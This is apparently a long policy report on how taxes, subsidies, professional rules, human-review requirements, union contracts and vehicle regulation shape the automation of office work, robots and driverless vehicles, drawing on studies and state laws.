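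The effect on jobs is weaker and less certain. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, an earlier version by Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), reported that affected firms increased employment. In the 2026 version, the average effect is indistinguishable from zero, and only firms with easy access to finance hired more people. Their sales and profits also improved afterwards, which suggests that the credit had led them to buy robots that were not worth the money. Firms short of cash invested less. According to Braun, a separate study by Kang and colleagues (2024) found that employment rose by about 3.8% at firms with revenues of 50 to 200 billion won, while earnings per worker fell.

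ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, treats the fall in installations as a warning that robot taxes discourage productive investment. The better results at firms with easy access to finance count against that reading, but the cuts at firms short of cash support it. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2025) went further, calling for a credit of 10% for all firms and 25% for strategic technologies, with the tax revenue from faster growth paying for education and retraining.

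Subsidies seem to have the opposite effect, as expected. *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that Japanese firms eligible for a similar credit bought more robots. In Finland, Braun, Hirvonen and colleagues (2022) found that firms used technology subsidies to make new kinds of products rather than to replace workers. A subsidy for machines may therefore eliminate few jobs in some places, so it is risky to assume that removing one will create many.

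### Paying firms to keep staff

A government could instead pay employers to keep workers. No country has tested a large retention credit aimed at automation, so the best evidence comes from the pandemic. The US government lent small firms about $800 billion and forgave the loans if the firms kept up their payroll. *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the program spent $170,000 to $257,000 for each job it preserved for a year, because most of the money went to firms that would have kept their workers anyway.

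A credit for employing insurance clerks would also go mostly to jobs that were not at risk. Suppose an insurer with 100 clerks plans to replace ten of them. A credit of $5,800 per clerk would remove the saving from replacing them, but the government would have to pay it for all 100, at a cost of $580,000. That is $58,000 for each job saved, more than it costs to employ a clerk. Limiting the credit to jobs at risk would be cheaper, but the insurer knows which jobs those are and has a reason to exaggerate the number.

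Automation also differs from a recession because the job does not later become profitable again. If the software's price fell from $48,000 to $24,000, the credit needed to keep the worker would rise from $5,800 to nearly $30,000 a year. A retention credit might still give more time to workers close to retirement, or to a town that would otherwise lose its main employer all at once.

Fraud adds to the cost. The US Employee Retention Credit, introduced during the pandemic, was worth up to $7,000 per worker per quarter in 2021. Firms could claim it years later, and in September 2023 the tax authority stopped processing new claims because so many looked improper.

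The AI Workforce Training Act (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House, would give firms a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on teaching their staff to use AI, up to $2,500 per person a year. The bill would not require firms to keep the people they train.

### Changing behaviour or raising money

Advocates of AI taxes often want both to discourage layoffs and to pay for their consequences, but these aims conflict. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) distinguishes taxes that correct harmful behaviour from taxes that redistribute gains or fund regulators. A tax meant to raise money works best when firms hardly react to it, whereas a corrective tax, such as the one that would close the gap in the layoff trap, succeeds when firms automate less to avoid it. If a robot tax cut purchases by 28%, it would also lose 28% of its base.

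The need for money could be substantial. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the US government will collect about $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026, against $404 billion in corporate taxes. If wages shrink as a share of national income, revenue will grow more slowly than the economy. Suppose a country taxes labour income at 40% and capital income at 20%. If the labour share falls from 60% to 55%, tax revenue drops from 32% of output to 31%. But if automation also makes the economy 12% larger, the government still collects 8.5% more.

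That may not be enough, because richer people also want more health care and schooling. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models this for the European Union, assuming that machines take over another 5% of tasks in private firms and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, but if public services expand in line with demand, the budget deficit widens by nearly one percentage point of national output. Almost all of this comes from the shift towards lightly taxed capital. The deficit therefore widens most in countries with a large gap between labour and capital taxes, and the increase in Slovakia and Greece is over triple that in Luxembourg and the Netherlands.

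The deficit would shrink by 1.5 points if governments held public services at their current level. Services could grow by 7.3% without adding to the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. Bastani and colleagues leave out any rise in unemployment, which would worsen public finances, and they compare two points in time without saying how long the change takes. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with the economic effects of AI, estimates that developed countries would lose 15% of their tax revenue in the worst case.

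A small AI tax could replace little payroll tax revenue. A 3% tax would need about $600 billion of AI revenue to raise 1% of what US payroll taxes bring in. In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings warn that a specific AI tax would slow adoption without raising enough to fix the public finances. They would tax capital in general more heavily. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, would tax capital gains as they build up or when heirs receive them, and change depreciation rules so that machines and workers compete on similar terms. The Tax Foundation would keep the current rules for deducting investment and tax the resulting profits.

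Casar replies that AI sales grow as AI replaces people, whereas corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. This suggests an AI tax would raise money when it is needed, but it does not answer the objection that taxing an input makes production less efficient. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, makes the stronger argument that the corporate income tax already fails to reach large multinational companies. In Jackson and Kanik's model, even a perfectly enforced profit tax could fall short at first, because a monopoly AI developer's profits only later become large enough to compensate the workers it displaces.

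Several economists on both sides of the argument favour taxing consumption, which continues whether people or machines do the work. About 170 countries have a value-added tax, a levy on sales at each stage of production, but the United States does not, and a new one would be unpopular. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, quoted in CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*, prefers reforms that make sense whether or not AI transforms the economy.

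The government could also use a consumption tax to pay for lower taxes on work, without having to define a robot or a token. If it abolished payroll taxes on the claims clerk and left the clerk's take-home pay unchanged, the job would cost the insurer about $46,200, less than the $48,000 software. But the clerk would pay part of the new tax when shopping, and might ask for higher wages to cover it. People who live on profits, savings or pensions would pay the rest, and would object because the plan would shift taxes from workers to them.

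## How do rules on the use of AI shape the automation of office and software work?

Taxing automation requires counting robots or tokens. Restricting how people use AI avoids this, because a rule needs only someone to hold responsible. This is a great advantage in office work, where an insurer can download a model and run it on computers it already owns. Robots and other machines are easier to control directly, since customs officers can stop them at a port and safety inspectors can shut them down. The same model can also either help a clerk draft letters or replace the clerk, so approving or banning the model would do little to determine which of these happens.

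Governments therefore attach their rules to a decision, a profession, an employer or a public contract.

### Reserving a profession for people

Illinois was the first US state to regulate AI in therapy. Under its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, only a licensed professional may offer therapy to the public. Therapists may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions or detect emotions, and they must approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates breaches and can fine offenders up to $10,000 for each one.

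Illinois therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing, insurance claims and note-keeping, although they need a client's written consent to record or transcribe sessions with it. So the law protects therapists from automation, but not receptionists or billing clerks. It also exempts self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy. A company could try to keep offering its chatbot in Illinois by calling it a wellness guide, and users might have much the same conversations with it as before.

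The state's community college law is looser. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0201*, in force since January 2026, requires a qualified person to teach each course and prohibits using AI as the "sole source of instruction". The act sets no fine. It also doesn't limit class size, so a college could comply while giving one lecturer three times as many students and using AI for most of the explaining and marking. State representative Paul Jacobs opposed the bill as too vague to work, according to The Center Square's *Banning AI instruction in college could stifle innovation, IL lawmaker says*.

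Seven states now ban AI therapy chatbots by one count (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*), but the laws differ. Tennessee's forbids companies to advertise a chatbot as able to act as a mental health professional, so a company could comply by changing its marketing (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). Maine's lets therapists use AI only for administration and limited support tasks. Delaware has barred any non-human entity from holding a licence as a doctor or nurse. States can also use existing licensing laws. Pennsylvania, for example, has sued over chatbots on Character.AI that posed as psychiatrists (Ruttenberg, 2026, *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*).

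A ban harms people who cannot find or afford a therapist and would have benefited from a cheaper substitute. Nobody has yet measured how many such people there are, or how many others the bans have protected from bad advice.

### A person behind every refusal

Human-in-the-loop rules allow the software but reserve one decision for a person. The best-known example is California's SB 1120 of 2024, which covers health insurers' decisions on whether a treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed clinician competent in the medical issue, not software, may refuse, delay or change care on those grounds. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) adds that insurers must open their tools to inspection and periodically review the tools' performance. The department shares enforcement with the Department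 of Managed Health Care, and a health plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime.

Seven other states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). They include Republican and Democratic states, and they acted despite a federal order meant to discourage state AI laws. The laws vary in how much they require of the human reviewer.

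| State | In force from | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | June 2026 | Only licensed health professionals may refuse care as medically unnecessary; insurers report how many refusals AI assisted |
| Iowa | July 2026 | AI may do the initial review but may not be the sole basis for refusing, delaying or downgrading a request |
| Indiana | July 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for paying a claim at a lower rate than billed; doctors' offices may not submit AI-prepared claims without review |
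| Georgia | January 2027 | AI may take part in decisions, but a licensed provider must review and approve each refusal |
| Utah | January 2027 | The reviewer must reach an independent medical judgement, and the insurer must disclose its use of AI |

Most of these laws restrict only refusals. Suppose clerks and nurses at an insurer used to read 1,000 requests a week. If software immediately approves 900 and marks 100 for refusal, the law requires a clinician to read only those 100. Patients lose little, because most get a faster answer. If a doctor who costs $150 an hour spends ten minutes on each of those reviews, they add an average of $2.50 per request across all 1,000 requests. But the laws don't protect the clerks and nurses who handled the other 900.

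The rule protects patients only if the reviewer examines each claim. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in the ProPublica investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims for tests that were not on a list accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed off on the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the account. At the reported speed, 300,000 claims take about 100 hours of doctors' time, while at ten minutes each they would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 25 doctors.

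The summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) shows that California already left such refusals to licensed clinicians before SB 1120. The new law therefore rules out the argument that software can count as the decision-maker, but an insurer could still employ a doctor to approve the software's refusals without reviewing them.

Even careful reviewers tend to follow an AI system's suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green,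 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concludes that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. Green also worries that the presence of a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable.

The mammography result is less bleak for insurance than it sounds, since experienced readers still caught almost half of the errors, more than a system with no reviewer would. It suggests that the reviewer's experience matters, and probably also whether the reviewer sees the software's answer before forming a view. But hiding the answer slows the review, and the insurer bought the software to save time. A federal bill listed in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) would make physicians attest that they exercised independent judgement before a private Medicare plan refused a request on the basis of AI output, and would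 let the government audit the process. An Oklahoma proposal would have required human review but not necessarily independent judgement, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

The reporting rules may matter more than the attestations, which are easy to sign. Maryland insurers must tell the state every quarter how many refusals they issued and whether software played a part, and the insurance commissioner can investigate a sharp rise. If patients overturned AI-assisted refusals on appeal much more often than other refusals, the commissioner would have some evidence that reviewers were approving them without proper review. These state rules generally cover only insurers that the state regulates. The Illinois law, for example, leaves out employers that insure their own staff.

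### Notice and impact assessment

A rule can also require a firm to tell people before it automates. Brookings describes a range of state bills that would make employers assess the effects of new technology on jobs before they deploy it or change workers' core duties. These are still proposals. (Bills that require firms to report AI-related layoffs mainly aim to produce data.)

Since 2021, German law has explicitly required employers with a works council, which staff elect to represent them, to inform it in good time of plans to use AI and discuss what they mean for people's work. An employer that fails to inform the council can be fined up to €10,000. The duty does not let the council veto the plans, but in firms with more than 20 employees, the employer must also negotiate compensation if a change seriously harms staff.

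Notice rules require firms to disclose their plans to automate, but don't stop them from going ahead. An insurer could file a thorough assessment, consult everyone and then replace all its claims clerks. The clerks gain time, which is worth a good deal if they would otherwise start looking for work on the same day as hundreds of colleagues. Customers lose almost nothing, apart from any benefits they miss while the firm waits to automate.

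Compliance has been poor where researchers have checked it. A 1988 US law requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff, and leaves workers to sue if they don't get it. The US General Accounting Office (2003) estimated in *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* that employers gave notice in only about 36% of the 2001 cases that appeared to fall under the law.

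Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain software to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias. Employers must also publish the results and notify candidates. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. These low numbers don't prove widespread law-breaking, because the law covers only software that weighs heavily in the decision. Employers judge for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption. An assessment law for automation would have the same weakness if firms could decide that a new tool merely "supports" their staff.

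### What the Hollywood writers bargained

A collective agreement can be more precise than a statute because the people who write it know the work. American film and television writers won terms on AI in 2023 after a long strike. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Writers Guild of America East, studios may not treat anything AI produces as literary material or require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers if material they give them came from AI.

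Under the agreement's most effective clause, a writer hired to rewrite an AI-generated script counts as its first writer and is paid accordingly. Writers earn less for rewriting a script than for writing one, so without the clause a studio could generate a draft and pay someone the lower rate to fix it. If an original script cost $100,000 and a rewrite $40,000, the studio would save $60,000. The union enforces the contract through arbitration, so writers do not depend on a government agency to notice a breach.

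Studios can still employ fewer writers. A writer may choose to use AI if the studio consents, and one who works twice as fast might do the work of two. A studio could also commission scripts that the agreement doesn't cover. Any cost to audiences is hard to detect because writers' fees are a small part of a large production's budget.

The next contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps these terms and adds little. According to the WGA's summary, a studio that licenses scripts for training a commercial AI system now has to tell the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the deal, including payment to writers. The guild gained no right to refuse the deal or to be paid. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* also found little about AI in the summary.

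A staffing requirement that doesn't mention AI may protect more jobs than the terms that do. The 2026 contract extends this requirement to more streaming and pay-television series. Studios must employ two writers during production, in addition to the person running the show, and can't use software to meet that number. The guild also reports that a contraction in the industry has cut the number of writing jobs, which no term about AI could have prevented.

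Few office workers could bargain for terms like the writers', because most have no union. Just under 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to one, and Brookings finds that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be unionised.

### Government as buyer and user

Public bodies are among the largest employers of office workers, and they can regulate their own use of AI through what they buy. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, tells the private insurers that run some of its plans that their AI must take account of each patient's circumstances. But in January 2026 it also began a pilot in six states in which contractors use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments. Clinicians make the final decision to refuse, but the contractors earn a share of the spending they avert. A contract that pays for refusals may influence reviewers more than any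 rule about independent judgement, and a public buyer can change the contract without new legislation.

Careless automation of a public office can do a lot of damage because citizens cannot go elsewhere. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse benefit claimants of fraud. The state reviewed about 22,000 accusations made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. Errors on that scale take staff time to correct and make other agencies wary of systems that might have worked.

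Canada's federal government tries to match safeguards to risk. Before using an automated decision system, departments must complete a questionnaire that places it on one of four levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The procedure speeds up the automation of minor decisions, because officials who have followed it have less to fear from approving a system. New York State has focused more on its own workforce, with a 2024 law that protects state employees from losing their positions or hours to automated systems. Residents pay for that protection if automated systems could do the work more cheaply, though the state can still shrink its workforce by not replacing people who retire.

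Governments can also influence what suppliers build through what they buy. If a state bought only claims software that showed reviewers the medical record before its recommendation, developers would have a reason to build that feature, and they might then sell the same version to private insurers. But government purchasing often takes longer than the life of an AI model, so a contract that specifies a particular product could leave an office with outdated software for years. Specifying a maximum error rate and a right to inspect the software would work better.

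### Protecting quality or protecting incumbents

Supporters of these rules have openly said they want to protect both the public and workers' jobs. The statement that accompanied the Illinois therapy law, quoted in Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025), promised to protect patients from "unregulated and unqualified AI products" and to protect the jobs of the state's therapists. Senator Mike Porfirio, who sponsored the college law, made the same promises about students and teachers. The California Medical Association sponsored that state's insurance law, according to its *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024).

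The quality argument is strong where users cannot judge the service they receive. Someone in a mental health crisis will struggle to tell a good chatbot from a dangerous one, and a patient whose insurer refuses an operation seldom sees the reasoning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024) warned that AI can reinforce human bias while appearing mathematically neutral. The bill benefited the doctors who backed it, but also any patient whose refusal was properly reviewed.

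Some details fit better with the explanation that these rules protect incumbents. *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reports that the Illinois therapy law leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional. Its consent rules therefore bind a psychiatric nurse but not a psychiatrist, although the patient's risk doesn't depend on the therapist's job title. Doctors answer to their own regulators, but Gilly argues that no other rule fills the gap.

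Research on licensing suggests that both explanations hold some truth. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compared occupations that some states license and others don't. Licensing raised wages and reduced employment. Customers valued the licensed service more highly, but this offset only about 80% of the rise in price, and the net loss to workers and customers together was 12% of the value the occupation created. States disagree about licensing these occupations, so the case for it is probably weaker than for surgeons or therapists. The study measured restrictions on people, and a ban on software that costs a few dollars a month could forgo a much larger saving, or prevent more harm.

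The Illinois act's permanent ban cannot show whether a therapy chatbot outperforms the average therapist or endangers its users, because it treats both kinds the same way. Utah is testing medical AI by experiment. Its "regulatory sandbox" lets officials waive laws for a company during a trial, and since January 2026 an AI service called Doctronic has renewed prescriptions there for $4, from a list of about 190 medicines. Doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

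Here human review is a test of the software, and the doctors' work ends if the software passes. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked officials to halt the programme, citing side effects and drug interactions, and that none of the five AI specialists who oversee it is a doctor. The board's members have an interest in keeping prescribing for doctors, but they also know more than the overseers about how prescribing goes wrong.

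The evidence so far is limited. Between January and September the service received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Even if none of 600 renewals caused harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as one in 200. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 renewals without an incident, or nearly four years at the present pace.

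## How does policy speed up or hold back robots and driverless vehicles?

Governments can control robots and driverless vehicles more directly than office software, because a company has to build, insure and power the machines and get them onto public roads or shop floors, and officials can intervene at each step. Officials also get more warning of job losses, because a state that registers every driverless truck can count them long before they displace many drivers.

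Policy affects how quickly robots and driverless vehicles are adopted in four main ways. Approval rules decide whether a machine may operate, public infrastructure can make it cheaper to run, liability rules determine what its accidents cost, and organised workers can sometimes block it. Approval matters most for driverless vehicles and organised labour matters most at ports, while factories need little permission to install robots.

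### Who approves a driverless vehicle

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle design, and states control licensing, registration and traffic law. The Department of Transportation's national strategy of September 2026 keeps this division and creates no binding obligations (Fischer 2026, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*). Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal standard yet tests how well the software drives. Waymo can therefore install its system in a conventional car without special federal permission. A robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals needs an exemption because the standards assume a human driver.

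Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, received an exemption from federal vehicle safety standards in July 2026. It allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, an announcement from the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that 2,500 is the legal maximum and that this is the first such exemption for a passenger-carrying driverless vehicle. Zoox can add at most 5,000 vehicles nationally under the exemption, while New York City alone has about 13,600 yellow taxis. The cap exists for safety reasons, but it also limits how quickly such vehicles can displace drivers. NHTSA is now rewriting its standards on brakes, wipers and gear displays, and expects that individual exemptions may then be unnecessary,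 which could remove this limit.

Minor rules can have large effects on trucks too. Federal regulations require a driver to set out warning signals around a stopped truck, which a truck without a driver can't do. The federal trucking regulator refused to exempt Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, but then granted it a temporary waiver in January 2026, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

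| Place | How approval works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles; NHTSA can exempt unusual designs | 2,500 exempt vehicles a year per manufacturer |
| California | The state issues permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment | 50,000 test miles per phase for light vehicles, 500,000 for heavy trucks |
| New York City | City and state must both approve testing | No driverless taxi service so far |
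| China | Ministries run national pilots; cities open particular roads | The scope of each pilot |
| European Union | An authority approves each vehicle type; each country controls its own roads | 1,500 vehicles per type per year under the 2022 rules |
| United Kingdom | A 2024 law requires vehicles to drive as safely as a careful and competent person | Full system due in 2027 |

California has the most demanding American rules. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a developer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to operate commercially. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. A heavy truck developer needs a million test miles over the two phases, which would take ten trucks a year at 100,000 miles each.

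The mileage shows basic competence but says little about rare accidents. By the statistical rule that applies to robot injuries, 500,000 miles without a particular kind of accident shows only that it probably happens less than once every 167,000 miles. Large trucks are in fewer than two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so most of the evidence about deaths has to come from the safety case.

Few companies get through California's permit process. When the California Assembly Transportation Committee counted permits, 36 companies could test with a driver, down from a peak of 58. Only six had received a permit to test without one, and three a permit to deploy driverless vehicles. After approval, the state can still limit a fleet's size, location or speed, and companies must direct their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. In October 2023 California suspended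 Cruise's driverless permits after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi service 14 months later.

Permits are much of the reason robotaxis have spread city by city. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, under Arizona's light rules. The service did not open to everyone in San Francisco until 2024, after state regulators had approved paid rides at all hours. By June 2026 Waymo was operating in ten US cities but not in New York. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes its absence there to opposition from the mayor, the taxi industry and unions. Virginia has no law specific to driverless vehicles. Waymo is already mapping roads there with people at the wheel, and a legislative group has recommended a phased pilot, according to All Virginia News' *Arlington wants a say as Virginia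 lawmakers weigh rules for self-driving cars* (2026).

Strict rules in one state may only move testing to another. Many Californian companies tested their heaviest trucks in Texas and other states because California offered no legal way to test them, according to the trade site Carrier Atlas. Legal definitions also leave gaps in regulation. *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that Cybercabs have appeared in New York without a permit because a person sits in the driver's seat and Tesla describes the system as "supervised".

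China and the United States differ most on infrastructure. In 2024 the Chinese government chose 20 cities to test networks that connect cars to roadside sensors and shared computing. Such sensors can warn a car about a cyclist hidden behind a bus, but a service that depends on them can expand only as fast as the government installs them. The US strategy relies on vehicles that work on existing roads, so road owners need not invest in special equipment. The federal government also plans to help by putting traffic rules into machine-readable form and sharing data on road closures.

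Common tests could speed up approval in several countries at once. In June 2026 a United Nations body approved a global technical regulation for driverless vehicles with support from the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the UK. The regulation has no legal force in the United States until NHTSA writes its own rule, which could take years.

### How safe driverless taxis are

Waymo has published the most detailed safety evidence. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers all its driverless miles up to January 2025. The researchers, most of whom work for Waymo, compared crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA with police records of human crashes in the same cities and on the same types of road. They adjusted the human figures because many minor injuries are never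 reported to the police. Waymo's vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than the human benchmark, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, with a plausible range of 87% to 99% for the junction figure.

Insurance claims are a useful check because insurers pay only when a vehicle's operator is liable. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covers 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims over that distance, while human drivers would be expected to have about 78 and 26.

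These results don't cover every road or company. The crash study excluded freeways, where speeds are higher. In November 2026, San Diego officials asked for more local control after a ban on Waymo using California's freeways and an incident at a trolley station, according to *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026). In Houston, a Waymo car tried to go the wrong way in a carpool lane in March, according to *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (ABC13 Houston, 2026). The company also recalled about 3,500 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded Texas road. A person might have avoided both mistakes easily, even if people crash more often overall. Waymo's record is also a poor reason to approve its competitors, since NHTSA is separately investigating crashes involving vehicles from another developer, Avride.

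These studies also can't show how often the cars kill people. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a lower rate would take about 250 million miles without a death. But if the early results are right, waiting for certainty would also lead to deaths. If driverless vehicles took over 1% of the 3.3 trillion miles that Americans drive each year and halved the death rate on those miles, they would prevent about 200 deaths a year.

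Liability rules determine how much companies pay when driverless vehicles crash. If a property claim cost $6,000 and an injury claim $30,000, the human drivers in the Swiss Re comparison would cost insurers 4.9 cents a mile and Waymo 0.5 cents. A single large verdict would erase that advantage. In 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system, or $9.60 a mile if spread over 25.3 million miles. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames lawyers who profit from accidents for delaying safer cars. Limiting damages would speed up adoption, especially by small developers, but would also shift part of the cost of a crash onto the people it injured.

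### The fight over a person in the cab

Requiring a driver is the most effective way to stop driverless vehicles from displacing drivers. For trucks, this removes most of the reason to automate. Drivers' pay and benefits make up about $1 of the $2.26 per-mile cost of running a US truck, according to the American Transportation Research Institute, an industry body. Federal rules also limit a truck driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a ten-hour rest. Excluding refuelling, a 1,000-mile trip at 60 miles an hour takes about 17 hours without a driver and 27 hours with one.

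California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human operator in heavy driverless trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. After the state began permitting such trucks in April 2026, the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, sued. According to the Teamsters (2026), officials used a shortcut meant for rule changes with economic effects below $50 million and claimed that no jobs would be lost. In its complaint, quoted by Missoula Current, the union warns that the trucks could eventually eliminate more than 200,000 jobs. Both estimates are extreme, since the union's depends on driverless trucks replacing every semi-truck driver in the state and the state's depends on developers spending heavily on trucks that replace nobody.

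California has allowed Aurora and Kodiak to begin testing autonomous trucks, according to Lockridge (2026), in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*. The permits may not last, because the Teamsters report that Xavier Becerra promised while campaigning for governor to reverse the truck rules, and Streetsblog California's *ClimatePlan Offers Becerra a Roadmap for Rethinking Transportation Priorities* (2026) treats Becerra as the next governor. Investors may hesitate to build truck depots in a state where one election could close the market to autonomous trucks.

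The Teamsters also argue that an 80,000-pound truck is too dangerous to run without a person. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its safety driver had been looking at a phone. In March 2026 federal investigators blamed two fatal crashes partly on drivers who relied too much on driver-assistance systems. A required operator could still help with a breakdown or a blocked road, though a remote worker might do some of this. California now requires remote drivers to have a permit and remote assistants to have a driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). These remote jobs are unlikely to replace all the lost driving jobs, because one assistant can help many vehicles.

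Congress could overrule the states. The BUILD America 250 Act, a transport bill that a House committee approved in May, would require people aboard driverless school buses and trucks carrying hazardous materials, but would let the federal trucking regulator override some stricter state rules. The SELF DRIVE Act would stop states and cities from banning driverless passenger cars. In its summer review, *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, the Eno Center for Transportation thought a passenger-vehicle law was unlikely to pass in the current session, partly because neither party has settled its position on jobs. After the November elections, Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, urged Congress to abandon the transport bill.

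Taxi drivers have had more success locally. A proposed Minneapolis ordinance would put paid safety monitors in driverless cars (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). At $16 an hour and two trips an hour, a monitor would add $8 to each trip, which could make the service unprofitable. In Massachusetts, a union representing 70,000 app drivers helped persuade the governor's office to drop a provision that would have legalised driverless ride services (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*).

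A bill in Washington, DC, would allow robotaxis but limit their number and tax them by the mile, with the revenue split between a labour support fund and public transport. Miles are much easier to count than AI tokens, but the tax may raise little money. At ten cents a mile, 1,000 cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would raise $5 million. If half went to 2,000 displaced drivers, each would receive $1,250 a year.

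### What the dockworkers won

Dockworkers' unions can slow port automation without a new law, because a small number of workers can stop the cargo. In June 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, suspended contract talks over a gate in Mobile, Alabama, that processed trucks without its members. It went on strike for three days that October. The resulting contract runs until September 2030 and raises wages by about 62% over six years.

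The contract prohibits fully automated terminals and equipment that works without people. Employers may introduce semi-automated machines, such as cranes that stack containers by themselves but need a person for part of the job, only after the two sides agree on staffing and job protections. This gives the union something close to a veto, but it can also accept automation in exchange for compensation. West Coast dockworkers did so in 1960, when employers agreed to pay about $5 million a year towards early retirement and guaranteed earnings in return for being allowed to mechanise. In 2008 the West Coast union accepted automated terminals, and operators in Los Angeles and Long Beach later built them.

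Public money can reinforce the union's position. The 2022 US climate law provided $3 billion for cleaner ports, but only for equipment that people operate or technology that people maintain. But governments can also speed up automation by paying for the deeper berths, stronger quays and power supplies that a terminal needs before it can install large automated cranes.

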